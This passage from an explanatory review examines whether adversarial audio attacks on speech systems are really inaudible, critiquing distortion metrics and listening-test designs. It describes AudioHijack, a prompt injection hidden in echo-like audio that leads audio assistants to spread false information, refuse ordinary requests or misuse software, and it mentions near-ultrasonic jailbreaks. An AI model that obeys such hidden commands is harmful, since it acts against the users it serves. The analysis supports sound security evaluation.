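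The support for a cut-off at 20 kHz is much weaker. Such a cut-off would count a 20.7 kHz tone at 90 dB SPL as inaudible, although the most sensitive listener in the 2019 group could hear that tone at 84 dB. It would also fail to count as inaudible some sounds that hardly anyone hears, such as the 100 Hz hum at 20 dB SPL described earlier. Adding a maximum level solves only the first problem, so the rule can be one way to show that a sound is inaudible but can't define inaudibility in general.

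A level limit also doesn't extend the evidence to people who weren't tested. If none of 26 young adults hears a tone, the true share of similar adults who can hear it could still be as high as 11%, by the usual 95% confidence calculation. The result is even weaker evidence about toddlers and teenagers. A couple in their sixties may not notice an 18 kHz tone in their living room for years, until their visiting grandchildren hear it.

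Dogs and some rodents use ultrasound, as Schneider, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Rediscovery of a seventh sense*, which keeps the 20 kHz definition. (The paper's own claim that humans can perceive ultrasound rests on one man, who is also a co-author.) Manufacturers sell devices that repel mice and stray cats with sound at around 18 to 22 kHz or higher, often above 100 dB SPL. A sound that no person in a house can hear may therefore be loud to the dog, and a dog that suddenly barks at the loudspeaker could lead its owner to investigate. A threat model needs to account for pets if it requires the attack to go unnoticed, but not if it requires only that people can't hear it.

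## Do numerical distortion limits match what listeners hear?

Many papers on altered recordings calculate how much the altered file differs from the original, without using a sound level or a masking model. They treat a small enough difference as evidence that people won't notice the change. The calculation needs no listeners or loudspeaker. When researchers have compared such measures with people's judgements, the simplest ones have matched poorly.

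### Four ways to measure a change

Write the original recording as a list of samples x₁ to xₙ and the perturbation as v₁ to vₙ, so that the altered recording is x + v. The simplest limit caps the largest change to any one sample:

max |vᵢ| ≤ ε

An L∞ limit caps the change to any one audio sample at a value ε. A single click of size ε and a hiss that reaches ε at every sample both meet the limit, although in one second of audio with 16,000 samples the hiss has 16,000 times the energy. The limit also doesn't depend on how loud the original is. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) mention an early attack that altered only the lower 8 of the 16 bits in a sample, which can change its value by up to 255 steps. A change of that size is 42 dB below the peaks of a recording that reaches the 16-bit maximum of about 33,000 steps, but only 12 dB below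 the peaks of a quiet one that never exceeds 1,000.

An L2 limit caps the perturbation's total energy, usually through its square root:

‖v‖₂ = √(Σ vᵢ²) ≤ ε

A short, loud burst can have the same total energy as a long, faint hiss. A steady noise also gains energy the longer it lasts, so a fixed cap on total energy is stricter for long recordings than for short ones.

Relative decibels compare the perturbation's peak with the original's:

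dBₓ(v) = 20 log₁₀(max |vᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

A more negative value means a smaller perturbation. According to Vadillo and Santana, papers on attacks against speech recognisers have generally accepted anything below −32 dB. This measure accounts for the loudness of the original only at its loudest instant, so a single cough into the microphone lowers the value for the entire recording.

The SNR replaces peaks with averages:

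SNR = 10 log₁₀(P(x) / P(v))

where P is the mean of the squared samples. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) writes it as 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖v‖₂), which gives the same number because the recording and the perturbation have equally many samples. An average over the whole recording conceals what happens at any particular moment.

All four measures also leave out frequency. Shuffling a perturbation's samples into a random order would turn a low hum into a hiss, which the ear is much more sensitive to, without changing any of the four numbers. Listeners' ratings confirm that energy alone is a poor guide to what listeners hear. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people consistently rated speech with perturbations better than speech with white noise of equal energy, especially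 at higher levels.

Audio engineers have long known that numerical measures of distortion can fail to match what listeners hear. *HarmonicAttack* (2025), a paper on removing audio watermarks, reports signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) but warns readers to interpret it with caution. It cites ITU-R BS.1387, an international standard on audio quality, which describes such conventional measures as no longer adequate for judging how modern audio systems sound.

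### Scores that imitate a listener

Two common scores try to do better by predicting people's judgements of speech. The first, Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ), passes the original and the altered recording through a simplified model of hearing and estimates how people would rate the result. Its basic form is

PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1D − 0.0309A

where D is the average audible difference between the two recordings and A is a similar average that gives extra weight to sounds the alteration has added. Scores run from about −0.5 to 4.5, and higher is better. Some versions convert the score to a scale closer to the 1-to-5 ratings that listeners give, so a 3 in one paper may not equal a 3 in another.

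Short-Time Objective Intelligibility (STOI) estimates whether people can still make out the words. It splits both recordings into frequency bands and short stretches of time, then checks whether their energy rises and falls in the same pattern:

STOI = average of r(Xⱼₘ, Yⱼₘ) over all bands j and stretches m

Here X and Y are the patterns in the original and the altered recording, and r is the correlation between them. It equals 1 when the two patterns rise and fall together exactly. A score near 1 predicts that the words will be easy to understand.

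STOI discards any moment when the original is more than 40 dB below its loudest moment, because silence contains no words, and it covers little above 4 kHz. Both choices make sense for predicting intelligibility, but they mean that a noise in a long pause, or a high whistle at any time, barely affects the score.

Even where STOI does respond, it is the wrong measure for an attacker who wants to hide, because intelligible speech can still sound badly distorted. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) reports altered speech with an STOI of about 0.90 but a PESQ quality score of only about 1.7. It also cautions that both scores, designed for speech, are less informative for music. *SafeSpeech* (2025), which describes a tool that adds noise to recordings to prevent voice cloning, nevertheless treats a higher STOI as a sign of better quality.

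A metric is also less reliable when researchers use it to shape the sound it scores. *SafeSpeech* uses STOI to shape its noise, so a high STOI for the finished audio is weaker evidence than the same score for audio made without using STOI. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*. When they tried using neural networks that score speech as targets for an attack on noise-removal software, the attack fooled the scoring network instead of making the speech unintelligible.

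### The same noise, one second later

Suppose a two-second recording contains one second of speech and one second of pause. Someone plays it through headphones in a quiet room. The speech reaches 65 dB SPL, and the faint background noise in the pause reaches 20 dB SPL. The same one second of noise, at 35 dB SPL and with a spectrum that follows the speech, could be added either under the speech or in the pause.

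In both cases the speech lasts as long as the noise and is 30 dB stronger, and the background adds almost nothing to the total, so the SNR is 65 − 35 = 30 dB. Only the timing of the noise differs, so the largest sample change, the total energy and the relative decibels are also the same.

| | Noise under the speech | Noise in the pause |
|---|---|---|
| SNR over the whole recording | 30 dB | 30 dB |
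| SNR within the second that contains the noise | 30 dB | −15 dB |
| Level in that second without the noise | 65 dB SPL | 20 dB SPL |
| Increase in level when the noise is added | 0.004 dB | 15 dB |
| STOI | slightly below 1 | about 1 |

The noise should be inaudible under the speech, since masking can hide noise of this shape at an SNR of 13 dB and the SNR here is 30 dB. In the pause, the noise raises the level by 15 dB. People can notice a change of about 1 dB, so anyone wearing the headphones would hear it. Because STOI's calculation discards the pause, it gives the better score to the noise that people hear.

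*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a real case close to this example. It analysed about four hours of Polish speech altered with an even background hiss, which had about 1/500 of the speech's energy (an SNR of 27 dB). The STOI was nearly perfect at 0.97, but the paper notes that people may faintly hear the hiss during pauses. It attributes the PESQ of 3.0 mainly to the hiss between words. The flaw therefore showed up in PESQ but had little effect on STOI.

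### Vadillo and Santana's listeners

Vadillo and Santana tested whether the usual decibel measure matches what people hear. They attacked a small program that recognises one-second recordings of ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". Each perturbation had to work on many recordings of a command, which requires more distortion than altering a single recording. They chose this harder task because they had considered perturbations tailored to single recordings "undoubtedly imperceptible". Their results are therefore a warning about larger perturbations and don't show that every small one is audible.

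The study's preprint, last revised in February 2021, describes 18 listeners. The journal version, *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (2022), describes 36, as does *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021), the University of the Basque Country's account for the public. The detailed results below come from the preprint's 18 listeners, but both versions conclude that the usual measures are unreliable.

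On the standard distortion measure, the perturbations averaged below −40 dB in every group of recordings that contained speech, well within the −32 dB limit. At least 89% of the recordings in each of those groups met the limit.

The researchers then measured the speech and the background separately. They counted as speech the continuous stretch that held about 95% of a recording's energy, and treated the rest as background. They also replaced the peak with the average size of the samples:

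dB_mean(x) = 20 log₁₀((1/n) Σ |xᵢ|)

As before, they subtracted the original's value from the perturbation's. Almost every recording still met the limit within the speech, but the great majority failed it in the background, where about half scored above −20 dB.

Each of the 18 listeners first heard 12 clips, some altered and some not. Each time, they identified the command and rated how natural the clip sounded from 1 to 5. They misidentified the command in only 13 of 216 answers, nine of them on unaltered clips. But they gave one of the two most natural ratings to 65.5% of the unaltered clips and only 33% of the altered ones.

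The listeners also took an ABX test, in which they heard the original recording, the altered version, and an unknown X, which was one of the two, and said which one X was. Guessing would be right half the time. The listeners chose correctly in 35 of 36 trials (97.2%) when the original was quiet, 33 of 36 (91.7%) when it was of medium loudness, and 20 of 36 (55.6%) when it was loud.

Perturbations that were well within the accepted limit on average were thus easy to hear in two of the three loudness groups. However, the decibel figures describe the full collection of recordings, not the clips that people heard. Relative decibels get worse when the original is quiet, so some of the quietest clips may have exceeded the limit. This is less likely to explain the result for the medium group.

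The results for the loud clips don't prove that the perturbations in them were inaudible, either. With only 36 trials, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 38% to 72%. If accuracy were 72%, listeners would have heard a difference in about 44% of trials, after correcting for guessing. "Loud" also refers to amplitude in the audio file, since the study didn't report sound levels at the ear.

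An online demonstration with the same title, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, lets visitors hear the problem for themselves. One sample scores −48 dB by the standard measure, far better than the limit requires, but −25 dB by the researchers' own measure of the background, which fails it. Another sample with the same standard score of −48 dB gets −30 dB by their measure. The two measures can even disagree about which of two samples is worse:

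| Sample | Standard measure | Background measure |
|---|---|---|
| One | −30 dB | −13 dB |
| Another | −32 dB | −7 dB |

The second sample scores slightly better on the standard measure, while the first scores clearly better on the background measure. Vadillo and Santana report that their background measure agrees better with listeners, but it requires speech to be clearly separated from background, which is feasible for a single spoken word but would be hard for a song. In the university's account, Vadillo says that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures, and calls the problem open.

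### Does SNR do any better with music?

Evidence on music supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers to compare original and altered ten-second clips. At least five people rated the similarity of each of 18,000 pairs. In a second test, people heard two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original.

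The researchers then checked whether common measures ranked the clips in the same order as the listeners. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relation. SNR had a correlation of 0.18 with the listeners' ratings and 0.26 with their choices. One measure based on a model of hearing did only slightly better, at 0.31 with the choices. The best existing measure reached 0.44, and the team's own measure, which they trained on these judgements, reached 0.65 on clips held back from training.

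These figures probably make SNR look worse than it would for noise alone, because the study mixed added noise with changes of pitch and speed. Speeding up a song slightly misaligns its samples with the original's, so the SNR drops sharply even though people hear nearly the same music. Listeners also judged how similar two clips sounded, often after an obvious change, whereas a claim of imperceptibility depends on whether they can detect any change at all.

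### AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues present AudioHijack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models*. This prompt-injection attack alters a recording that a user later gives to an assistant. The altered recording resembles one with natural echo, and Chen and colleagues call the perturbations "highly imperceptible to users".

Chen and colleagues report that the attack had average success rates of 79% to 96% across 13 audio-language models on previously unseen user instructions, depending on the type of misbehaviour. Both the lowest and highest averages are for making an assistant misuse other software, which was tested only on the three models that could operate it. For the other five types, such as spreading false information or refusing ordinary requests, the averages over all 13 models were 84% to 94%. The attack worked much less often on one model, SpeechGPT, with success rates of 15% to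 42%. On three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, success ranged from 14% to 98%, depending on the agent and the misbehaviour.

The evidence for stealth is of a different kind. The paper's ethics statement says that no human subjects took part in any of the experiments, so the claim about users rests on calculated scores and pictures of the sound's spectrum. (The researchers also put samples online for readers to judge.) The scores cover five models and 15 original recordings, of which five were speech. The average SNR was 29.3 dB for speech, 28.6 dB for other sounds and 30.1 dB for music. Chen and colleagues calculated PESQ and STOI only for speech, and compared the results with those of more conventional attacks, including this one:

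| | AudioHijack, speech | Conventional attack, speech |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for the comparison | Original with echo added | Original |
| SNR | 29.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| PESQ | 3.16 | 2.23 |
| STOI | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The choice of reference matters a great deal. Let x be the original, xₑ the original with ordinary echo, and x̂ the attack audio. The full change that the attacker makes is then

x̂ − x = (x̂ − xₑ) + (xₑ − x)

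and the reported SNR covers only the first bracket. At about 29 dB, this part has roughly 1/800 of the recording's power. The second bracket is the echo itself, which the score leaves out.

Chen and colleagues had a good reason to measure SNR against an echoing version of the recording. Even a harmless echo changes almost every sample, so an SNR measured against the original would be low whether or not people minded the echo. Schwarzer and colleagues make a similar point about squared error, which can become very large when a recording is delayed by a few milliseconds. The comparison with an echoing version is a reasonable way to measure how closely the attack resembles natural echo.

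But the paper's threat model has a stronger requirement, that people be unable to tell the altered audio from its benign counterpart. The scores don't establish that, and they leave out the echo, which a user who knows the original might notice.

AudioHijack's PESQ of 3.16 is well below the maximum, even with the echo excluded. It is close to the 3.0 in *TransferBreaker*, where people may faintly hear hiss in the pauses. Different kinds of sound can have the same score, so the similarity doesn't prove that listeners would hear AudioHijack's perturbation, but the score isn't evidence that they can't.

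The STOI of 0.92 means that the original words should remain easy to understand. It barely supports the claim of stealth, because the conventional attack in the table scored 0.90, and Chen and colleagues describe the noise from such attacks as easily perceptible. The two attacks differ more clearly in SNR and PESQ. But the two columns use different references, so the 7 dB improvement doesn't mean that AudioHijack stays closer to the original.

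On this evidence, AudioHijack's audio may well be *unsuspicious*, since people hear echo every day and rarely wonder about it, but confirming that would require tests with listeners. Descriptions of such work tend to get stronger as it spreads. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary of work by researchers in China and Singapore, where AudioHijack's authors are based. The summary calls the signals "inaudible", which no SNR or PESQ score could establish.

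### Why researchers still use the numbers

The main advantage of numerical limits is speed, since playing thousands of altered recordings to people is hardly practical. In the study by Liu and colleagues, five ratings for each of 18,000 pairs come to 90,000 ratings. At 20 seconds per rating, that is 500 hours of listening, not counting breaks or the second test. A computer can calculate the SNR of every pair in minutes and repeat the calculation whenever the researchers change something.

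Numerical distortion measures give repeatable results, whereas two groups of listeners may differ. This makes the measures useful for comparing defences, as Carlini and colleagues argued. However, Schwarzer and colleagues couldn't use one such measure, PESQ, because its owners didn't grant them an academic licence.

Simple limits also sometimes match what listeners hear. Schwarzer and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that limits on sample values kept perturbations imperceptible in attacks on speaker verification and in some easier attacks on speech recognisers. Attacks that had to make a recogniser produce a whole sentence chosen by the attacker seemed to need larger perturbations than such limits allow. A limit that worked for an easy attack may therefore fail for a hard one, either because the attack stops working or because researchers relax the limit until people can hear the perturbation.

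A sensible compromise is to calibrate the limit with a listening test. Researchers could play a few hundred clips to listeners, find the value at which people begin to hear the perturbation, and apply that value to thousands of other clips. Those clips would have to resemble the tested ones in loudness, pauses and type of sound, because a limit of −32 dB calibrated on loud, continuous speech would still allow an audible hiss between a quiet speaker's words.

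## What would a listening test have to show?

A distortion limit calibrated on listeners and a direct claim that people can't hear an attack are both only as reliable as the listening test behind them. People may hear something and not report it because they are unsure or because the question doesn't prompt them to mention it. A small or badly chosen group may also miss a sound that others would hear.

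### Hearing a sound and saying so

Suppose researchers play someone 100 altered clips and 100 unaltered ones in random order, and after each clip ask whether it contained any noise. A "yes" is a hit if the clip was altered and a false alarm if it wasn't.

Signal detection theory, the usual framework for analysing such answers, assumes that every clip gives the listener some amount of evidence for noise. The amount varies between plays of the same clip because the listener's attention and neural responses fluctuate. Altered clips give more evidence on average than unaltered ones, but the two ranges overlap. The listener says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

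Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to separate sensitivity from willingness to say "yes":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence from altered and unaltered clips, and is 0 for a listener who can't tell them apart. c is positive for listeners who are reluctant to say "yes" and negative for those who say it readily.

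| Listener | "Yes" to altered clips | "Yes" to unaltered clips | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 16% | 2% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Eager | 69% | 69% | 0 | −0.5 |

Answers to altered clips alone could suggest that the perturbation is nearly inaudible to the cautious listener, who is about as sensitive as the neutral one. They would also suggest that the eager listener hears it well, although that person can't hear it at all. A test also needs answers to unaltered clips to separate a listener's sensitivity from their tendency to report a change.

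People who are reluctant to report what they hear can easily seem unable to hear it. Stanislaw and Todorov mention experiments in which people seemed to need a stronger stimulus to recognise swear words than neutral words, perhaps only because they hesitated to report the swear words. They also note that factory inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. Someone who reviews an assistant's recordings all day might likewise become less willing to flag one.

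The calculation of d′ assumes that both kinds of evidence follow bell curves with the same spread. Researchers can't check this assumption with a yes/no test, but they can by asking listeners how confident they are, because each level of confidence then serves as a separate criterion.

### What each question tests

In a forced-choice test, listeners hear two clips and have to pick the altered one. They must answer even when unsure, so caution about reporting a faint difference hardly affects the result. An ABX test also forces a choice, but listeners have to remember two sounds while matching a third to one of them.

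That extra demand lowers scores. Under a common model of these tasks, someone with a d′ of 1 would be right 69% of the time on an unbiased yes/no test, 76% when picking the altered clip from a pair, and about 60% on an ABX test. An ABX score close to 50% is therefore weaker evidence of inaudibility than the same score on the pair test.

| Format | Typical question | Standard it tests | Main weakness |
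|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does this clip contain noise? | Inaudible | Depends on the listener's caution |
| Forced choice | Which of these two clips is altered? | Inaudible | Victims seldom have both versions |
| ABX | Is X the same as A or B? | Inaudible | Hard on memory |
| Transcription | What words did you hear? | Unintelligible | Misses partial understanding |
| Quality rating | How good does this clip sound? | Unsuspicious, but only indirectly | Poor sound may seem perfectly normal |
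| Surprise question | Did you notice anything unusual just now? | Unnoticed | Works only once per person |

Results vary with the question even after correcting for bias. The percentages from Qin and colleagues' 2019 study convert to a d′ of about 0.14 when listeners judged whether a single clip contained noise, but 0.58 when they picked the original from a pair. With only one clip, listeners couldn't tell whether a faint hiss came from the attack or from the original recording.

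One study can use several test formats. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) asked people whether a clip was clean, whether two clips were identical and which of two was the original. It also had them rank four altered versions by quality and transcribe speech.

A listening test's format has to match the claim it is meant to support. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) describes an "ABX preference test" in which 30 people judged 20 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair were altered, and participants chose the one that sounded more like the original. The test can show that one attack is less noticeable than another, but the less noticeable one may still be easy to hear.

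A single study can also support one standard and undermine another. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports a survey of 25 people about each of six altered clips. None of them heard the hidden phrase, but 32% felt that something was abnormal about one of the clips, and one comment compared its sound to birds in the background. The phrases were apparently unintelligible, but that clip still raised suspicion. Even when participants saw a list of possible phrases, no more than two people per clip chose the correct one. However, more than half chose the option of saying they hadn't caught anything, so cautious listeners could have left a vague impression unreported.

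A test of whether listeners become suspicious also needs genuine recordings of similar quality for comparison, because the briefly trained listeners in Travers and colleagues' study called many genuine recordings abnormal too.

### When nobody expects a sound

Most of these formats tell people to listen, so they can't show whether an attack would go unnoticed. The best model for a test of noticing comes from vision research. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had people judge which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared off to one side. When asked afterwards, 28.6% said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. The researchers then told participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected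 by chance.

Later experiments included people who were shown no extra object. In the fifth, about 7% of them reported something unusual, compared with 71% of those who were shown one. From these rates, Nartker and colleagues calculated a c of 0.45, which means people were generally reluctant to say they had noticed anything. The five experiments needed about 25,000 participants because each person can be surprised only once.

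The same figures may not apply to hearing, but the design would transfer well. Participants could do an ordinary task while an attack sound played for half of them, then answer a single question about whether they had noticed anything.

In such a test, whether listeners say they heard a sound matters as well as how well they can detect it. People who half-hear a sound and dismiss it won't unplug the assistant, so their tendency to dismiss faint sounds helps the attacker. But that tendency can change much faster than their hearing. A news report about hidden commands might make the same people pay attention to a noise they would have ignored the day before.

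### What transcription missed

Transcription also depends on what people are willing and able to report. In 2016, researchers played listeners garbled speech that a speech recogniser could still transcribe. No listeners managed to transcribe the commands made by the stronger of two methods, and the researchers concluded that none of them had understood the commands and that people believed the audio wasn't speech.

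In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) made new clips with that method and asked easier questions. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments, excluded those who failed attention checks, and fixed their designs and analyses in advance. Chance accuracy was 50% in every experiment.

| Experiment | What participants did | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose which of two clips contained speech | 70.6% |
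| 2 | Labelled single clips as speech or not | 62.2% |
| 3 | Chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| 4 | Did the same, but saw the options only after the clip | 67.8% |
| 5 | Chose the answer to a spoken arithmetic problem | 64.6% |

In the first experiment, listeners heard each of 54 garbled phrases once forwards and once backwards. The two versions had the same length, loudness and mix of frequencies, so listeners could succeed only by hearing something speech-like in one of them. In the second experiment, they judged the same clips one at a time. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, partly because judging a single clip is harder at any level of sensitivity. Sensitivity itself, measured by d′, fell only from about 0.77 to 0.62.

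The third experiment required some understanding of the words. Participants might hear "It is no use crying over spilled" and then choose between "milk" and a word that completed a different phrase. The options could have told them what to listen for, so in the fourth experiment the options appeared only after the clip had finished. People who played the clip once still got 69.8% right.

The arithmetic problems, such as "six minus two", tested whether people could follow a whole message. Someone who heard only the word "minus" might do better than chance by picking the smaller number. Lepori and Firestone therefore separately analyzed the trials where that strategy would give the wrong answer. Accuracy on those was 67.8%, so partial hearing doesn't explain the result.

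An ordinary user would probably do worse than these participants, who knew that there were hidden messages. The 20 phrases in the third and fourth experiments were also the ones that earlier listeners had most often classified correctly. When Lepori and Firestone repeated the first experiment with clearer reminders about the attention checks, accuracy was 63.8%. The attack was designed for a recogniser that was already old-fashioned, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer attacks. Lepori and Firestone expect ultrasonic attacks to remain incomprehensible.

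Still, the experiments show that a listener can understand a fair amount even when the transcription score is zero. A user may not need to understand the whole sentence to recognise a command. Someone who catches only the digits "9-1-1" in otherwise unintelligible audio may realise what their phone is about to do.

### How engineers test for faint flaws

Audio engineers have long needed to know whether anyone can hear the damage done by compression. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes a standard for testing this, BS.1116, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015). It is meant for flaws so small that people can detect them only under strictly controlled conditions.

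In each trial, a listener has three recordings. The first is the original, labelled as such. The other two, unlabelled and in random order, are the altered version and a second copy of the original. The listener can repeat the recordings at will and switch between them almost instantly, because people don't remember fine details of a sound for long. The listener then grades the two unlabelled recordings from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), and researchers analyse the difference between the grades. Someone who can't hear the alteration will mark down the unlabelled original about as often as the altered version.

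All the listeners are experts. They train beforehand, preferably in small groups so they can discuss the flaws they find, and for the most sensitive tests they hear all the material in advance. Researchers look for the recordings most likely to expose a flaw. Because tired listeners give unreliable grades, researchers schedule no more than 10 to 15 trials in a session, followed by a rest at least as long as the session. According to the standard, 20 listeners are often enough in a tightly controlled test, but more are needed when the flaws are nearly inaudible.

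These experts don't represent the public, and ITU doesn't intend them to. The demanding procedure is meant to reveal problems that the public might discover only after long use. It also suits claims that an attack is inaudible, because an attacker may play the sound to many people and a reviewer may replay it many times.

The most useful rule for attack papers is that when listeners detect no difference, researchers must show that the test was sensitive enough to reveal one. They can do this by including anchors, which are clips with flaws that experts can hear but untrained people can't. If every listener identifies the anchors but not the altered recordings, the result is evidence that the alteration is inaudible to those listeners. If some listeners miss the anchors, the researchers have to replace those listeners and run the test again.

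The standard needs adapting for near-ultrasound. It specifies loudspeaker performance only up to 16 kHz, so equipment that meets it may reproduce higher frequencies badly. Training also doesn't restore high-frequency hearing, so a sound engineer with 30 years' experience may be an unsuitable listener for testing whether an 18 kHz tone is audible.

### Null results in attack papers

Attack papers have sometimes accepted null results on much weaker evidence. In *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018), eight listeners judged each of 50 pairs in an ABX test and got 54% right. The paper calls the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals. If the 400 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 59%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing, but also scores that would reflect a noticeable ability to hear the difference.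 The researchers had also rebuilt both versions from a simplified representation of the sound, so the test didn't measure any damage from that step.

*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) reports an online test in which 19 people each completed 25 ABX trials. The result wasn't significantly different from guessing, and the paper concludes that this establishes the attacks' ability to fool listeners. That conclusion doesn't follow, because testing fewer people makes it harder to rule out guessing. If a non-significant result were enough, researchers could more easily establish that an attack is inaudible by running a smaller, more careless study.

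Schwarzer and colleagues ran a more careful listening test of their attacks on noise-removal software, with 15 audio and multimedia researchers who had high-quality equipment. Each completed an ABX test with 12 pairs of five-second clips, plus two attention checks in which the alteration was much larger. The average score was slightly but not significantly above 50%, and individual scores varied considerably. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less conservative statistical test might have found a significant difference, and they claim only preliminary support for imperceptibility.

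### The *Sirens' Whisper* test

*Sirens' Whisper* reports a larger ABX test of its near-ultrasonic jailbreaks. The 32 participants, aged 21 to 63, sat about a metre from a loudspeaker playing at roughly 70 dB. In each trial, one of the two labelled clips contained only a recorded background from one of five settings, and the other contained the same background plus the attack sound. After each setting, participants also rated how similar the labelled clips sounded, from 1 (clearly different) to 5 (indistinguishable).

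Every column in the table except the last gives the paper's results. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this far from 50% if everyone were guessing.

| Setting | Correct | p-value | Similarity rating | Upper limit on real detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 52.1% | 0.614 | 4.995 | 18% |
| Office | 47.5% | 0.516 | 4.985 | 9% |
| Restaurant | 48.3% | 0.718 | 4.985 | 11% |
| Park | 52.5% | 0.516 | 4.970 | 19% |
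| Street | 49.2% | 0.829 | 4.920 | 12% |

The last column depends on the number of trials, which the description of the study doesn't give. The p-values match 192 trials per setting, or six per person, with 100 correct answers in the quiet setting and 91, 93, 101 and 94 in the others. The 95% confidence interval for 100 correct answers out of 192 is about 45% to 59%.

The correction for guessing used earlier converts a score into real detections. If people hear the sound in a share r of trials and guess in the rest, they are right in a share p = r + (1 − r)/2 of all trials, so

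r = 2p − 1

This gives 18% at the top of the interval, where p is 59%. The best estimate for the quiet setting is only 4%, but listeners could have heard the sound in almost one trial in five without producing a significant result.

The correction assumes that people either hear a sound fully or not at all. Signal detection theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees, and under that assumption the data leave even more doubt about imperceptibility. A score of 59% on an ABX test corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of nearly 1, at which a listener would pick the altered clip from a pair about 75% of the time.

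Combining the five settings gives 479 correct answers out of 960, almost exactly half. If all the trials were independent, the upper limit on real detections would fall to about 6%. This is much stronger evidence, but each person contributed 30 of the answers, and some people hear high frequencies far better than others. If one of the 32 had heard the attack every time while everyone else guessed, the expected total would be 495, or 51.6%, which looks like chance. Yet a guesser would match that person's score of 30 out of 30 less than once in a billion attempts. The paper reports only averages, so readers can't check for such a listener.

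The similarity ratings support the paper's conclusion. The quiet clips got the highest similarity rating and the street clips the lowest. If people could faintly hear the attack, they should have noticed it most easily in the quiet clips, so the ratings suggest that the few differences people reported had little to do with the attack.

Other features of the test also make it less convincing. The paper calls it a standard ABX test, but the unlabelled clip could contain any of six attack sounds, so it didn't necessarily match either labelled clip. This would make a faint difference less useful to a listener who heard one. The paper also mentions no hearing tests and no trials with a sound that participants should have been able to hear. Without such trials, readers can't tell whether participants missed the attack because it was inaudible or because they weren't paying attention. The researchers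 adjusted all the clips to a consistent loudness and gave no separate levels for the background and the attack, so the "quiet" setting may not have been very quiet.

The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The lowest p-value is 0.523 in the text but 0.516 in the table. The percentages fit 240 trials per setting, and four of the five don't exactly match 192. A similarity rating of 4.995 is impossible if each of the 32 participants gave one whole-number rating, because a single 4 would lower the average to 4.969. These mismatches hardly change the conclusions (with 240 trials, the upper limit for the quiet setting would be 17% instead of 18%), but they leave it unclear how many answers the researchers counted.

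### Testing for inaudibility instead of assuming it

In the usual statistical test, researchers assume that listeners are guessing unless there is strong evidence otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on whoever believes that the attack is audible. An equivalence test reverses this burden. Researchers first decide how large an effect they could ignore, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

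Suppose a threat model allows real detections in up to 10% of trials, which corresponds to a score of 55%. A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, but only the upper limit matters for an attack. With the usual one-sided 95% limit, the data from the quiet setting of *Sirens' Whisper* rule out only scores above about 58%, so the attack fails the test because a score over 55% is still possible. The combined data rule out scores above about 53%, so the attack passes if the trials are independent.

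A listening test can show that people detect an attack less than a certain percentage of the time, but not that nobody will ever hear it. The lower that percentage, the more trials the test needs. If an attack is truly inaudible, researchers need about 610 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that people detect it less than 10% of the time, about 2,500 trials for 5%, and about 62,000 for 1%.

The acceptable detection rate depends on how the attacker would use the sound, so it can't be determined by statistics. A 10% chance of detection may seem low for a sound that plays once, but if it plays seven times and each play is independent, the listener has a 52% chance of hearing it at least once.

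### The missing teenagers

Even a successful equivalence test applies only to people like those who took part. The youngest participant in the *Sirens' Whisper* study was 21, and the ability to hear near-ultrasound starts to decline in late adolescence. The paper doesn't say how many of the 32 participants were in their twenties and how many in their fifties. If most were over 40, they would probably have scored near 50% even if a younger person could easily hear the sound.

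Even if none of the 32 adults could hear the attack, up to 9% of similar adults might, by the same calculation as for the 26 young adults tested in 2019. The 32 included no teenagers or children, so there is no such limit for those groups. Yet the threat model requires that the attack not alert nearby users, who in many homes include children.

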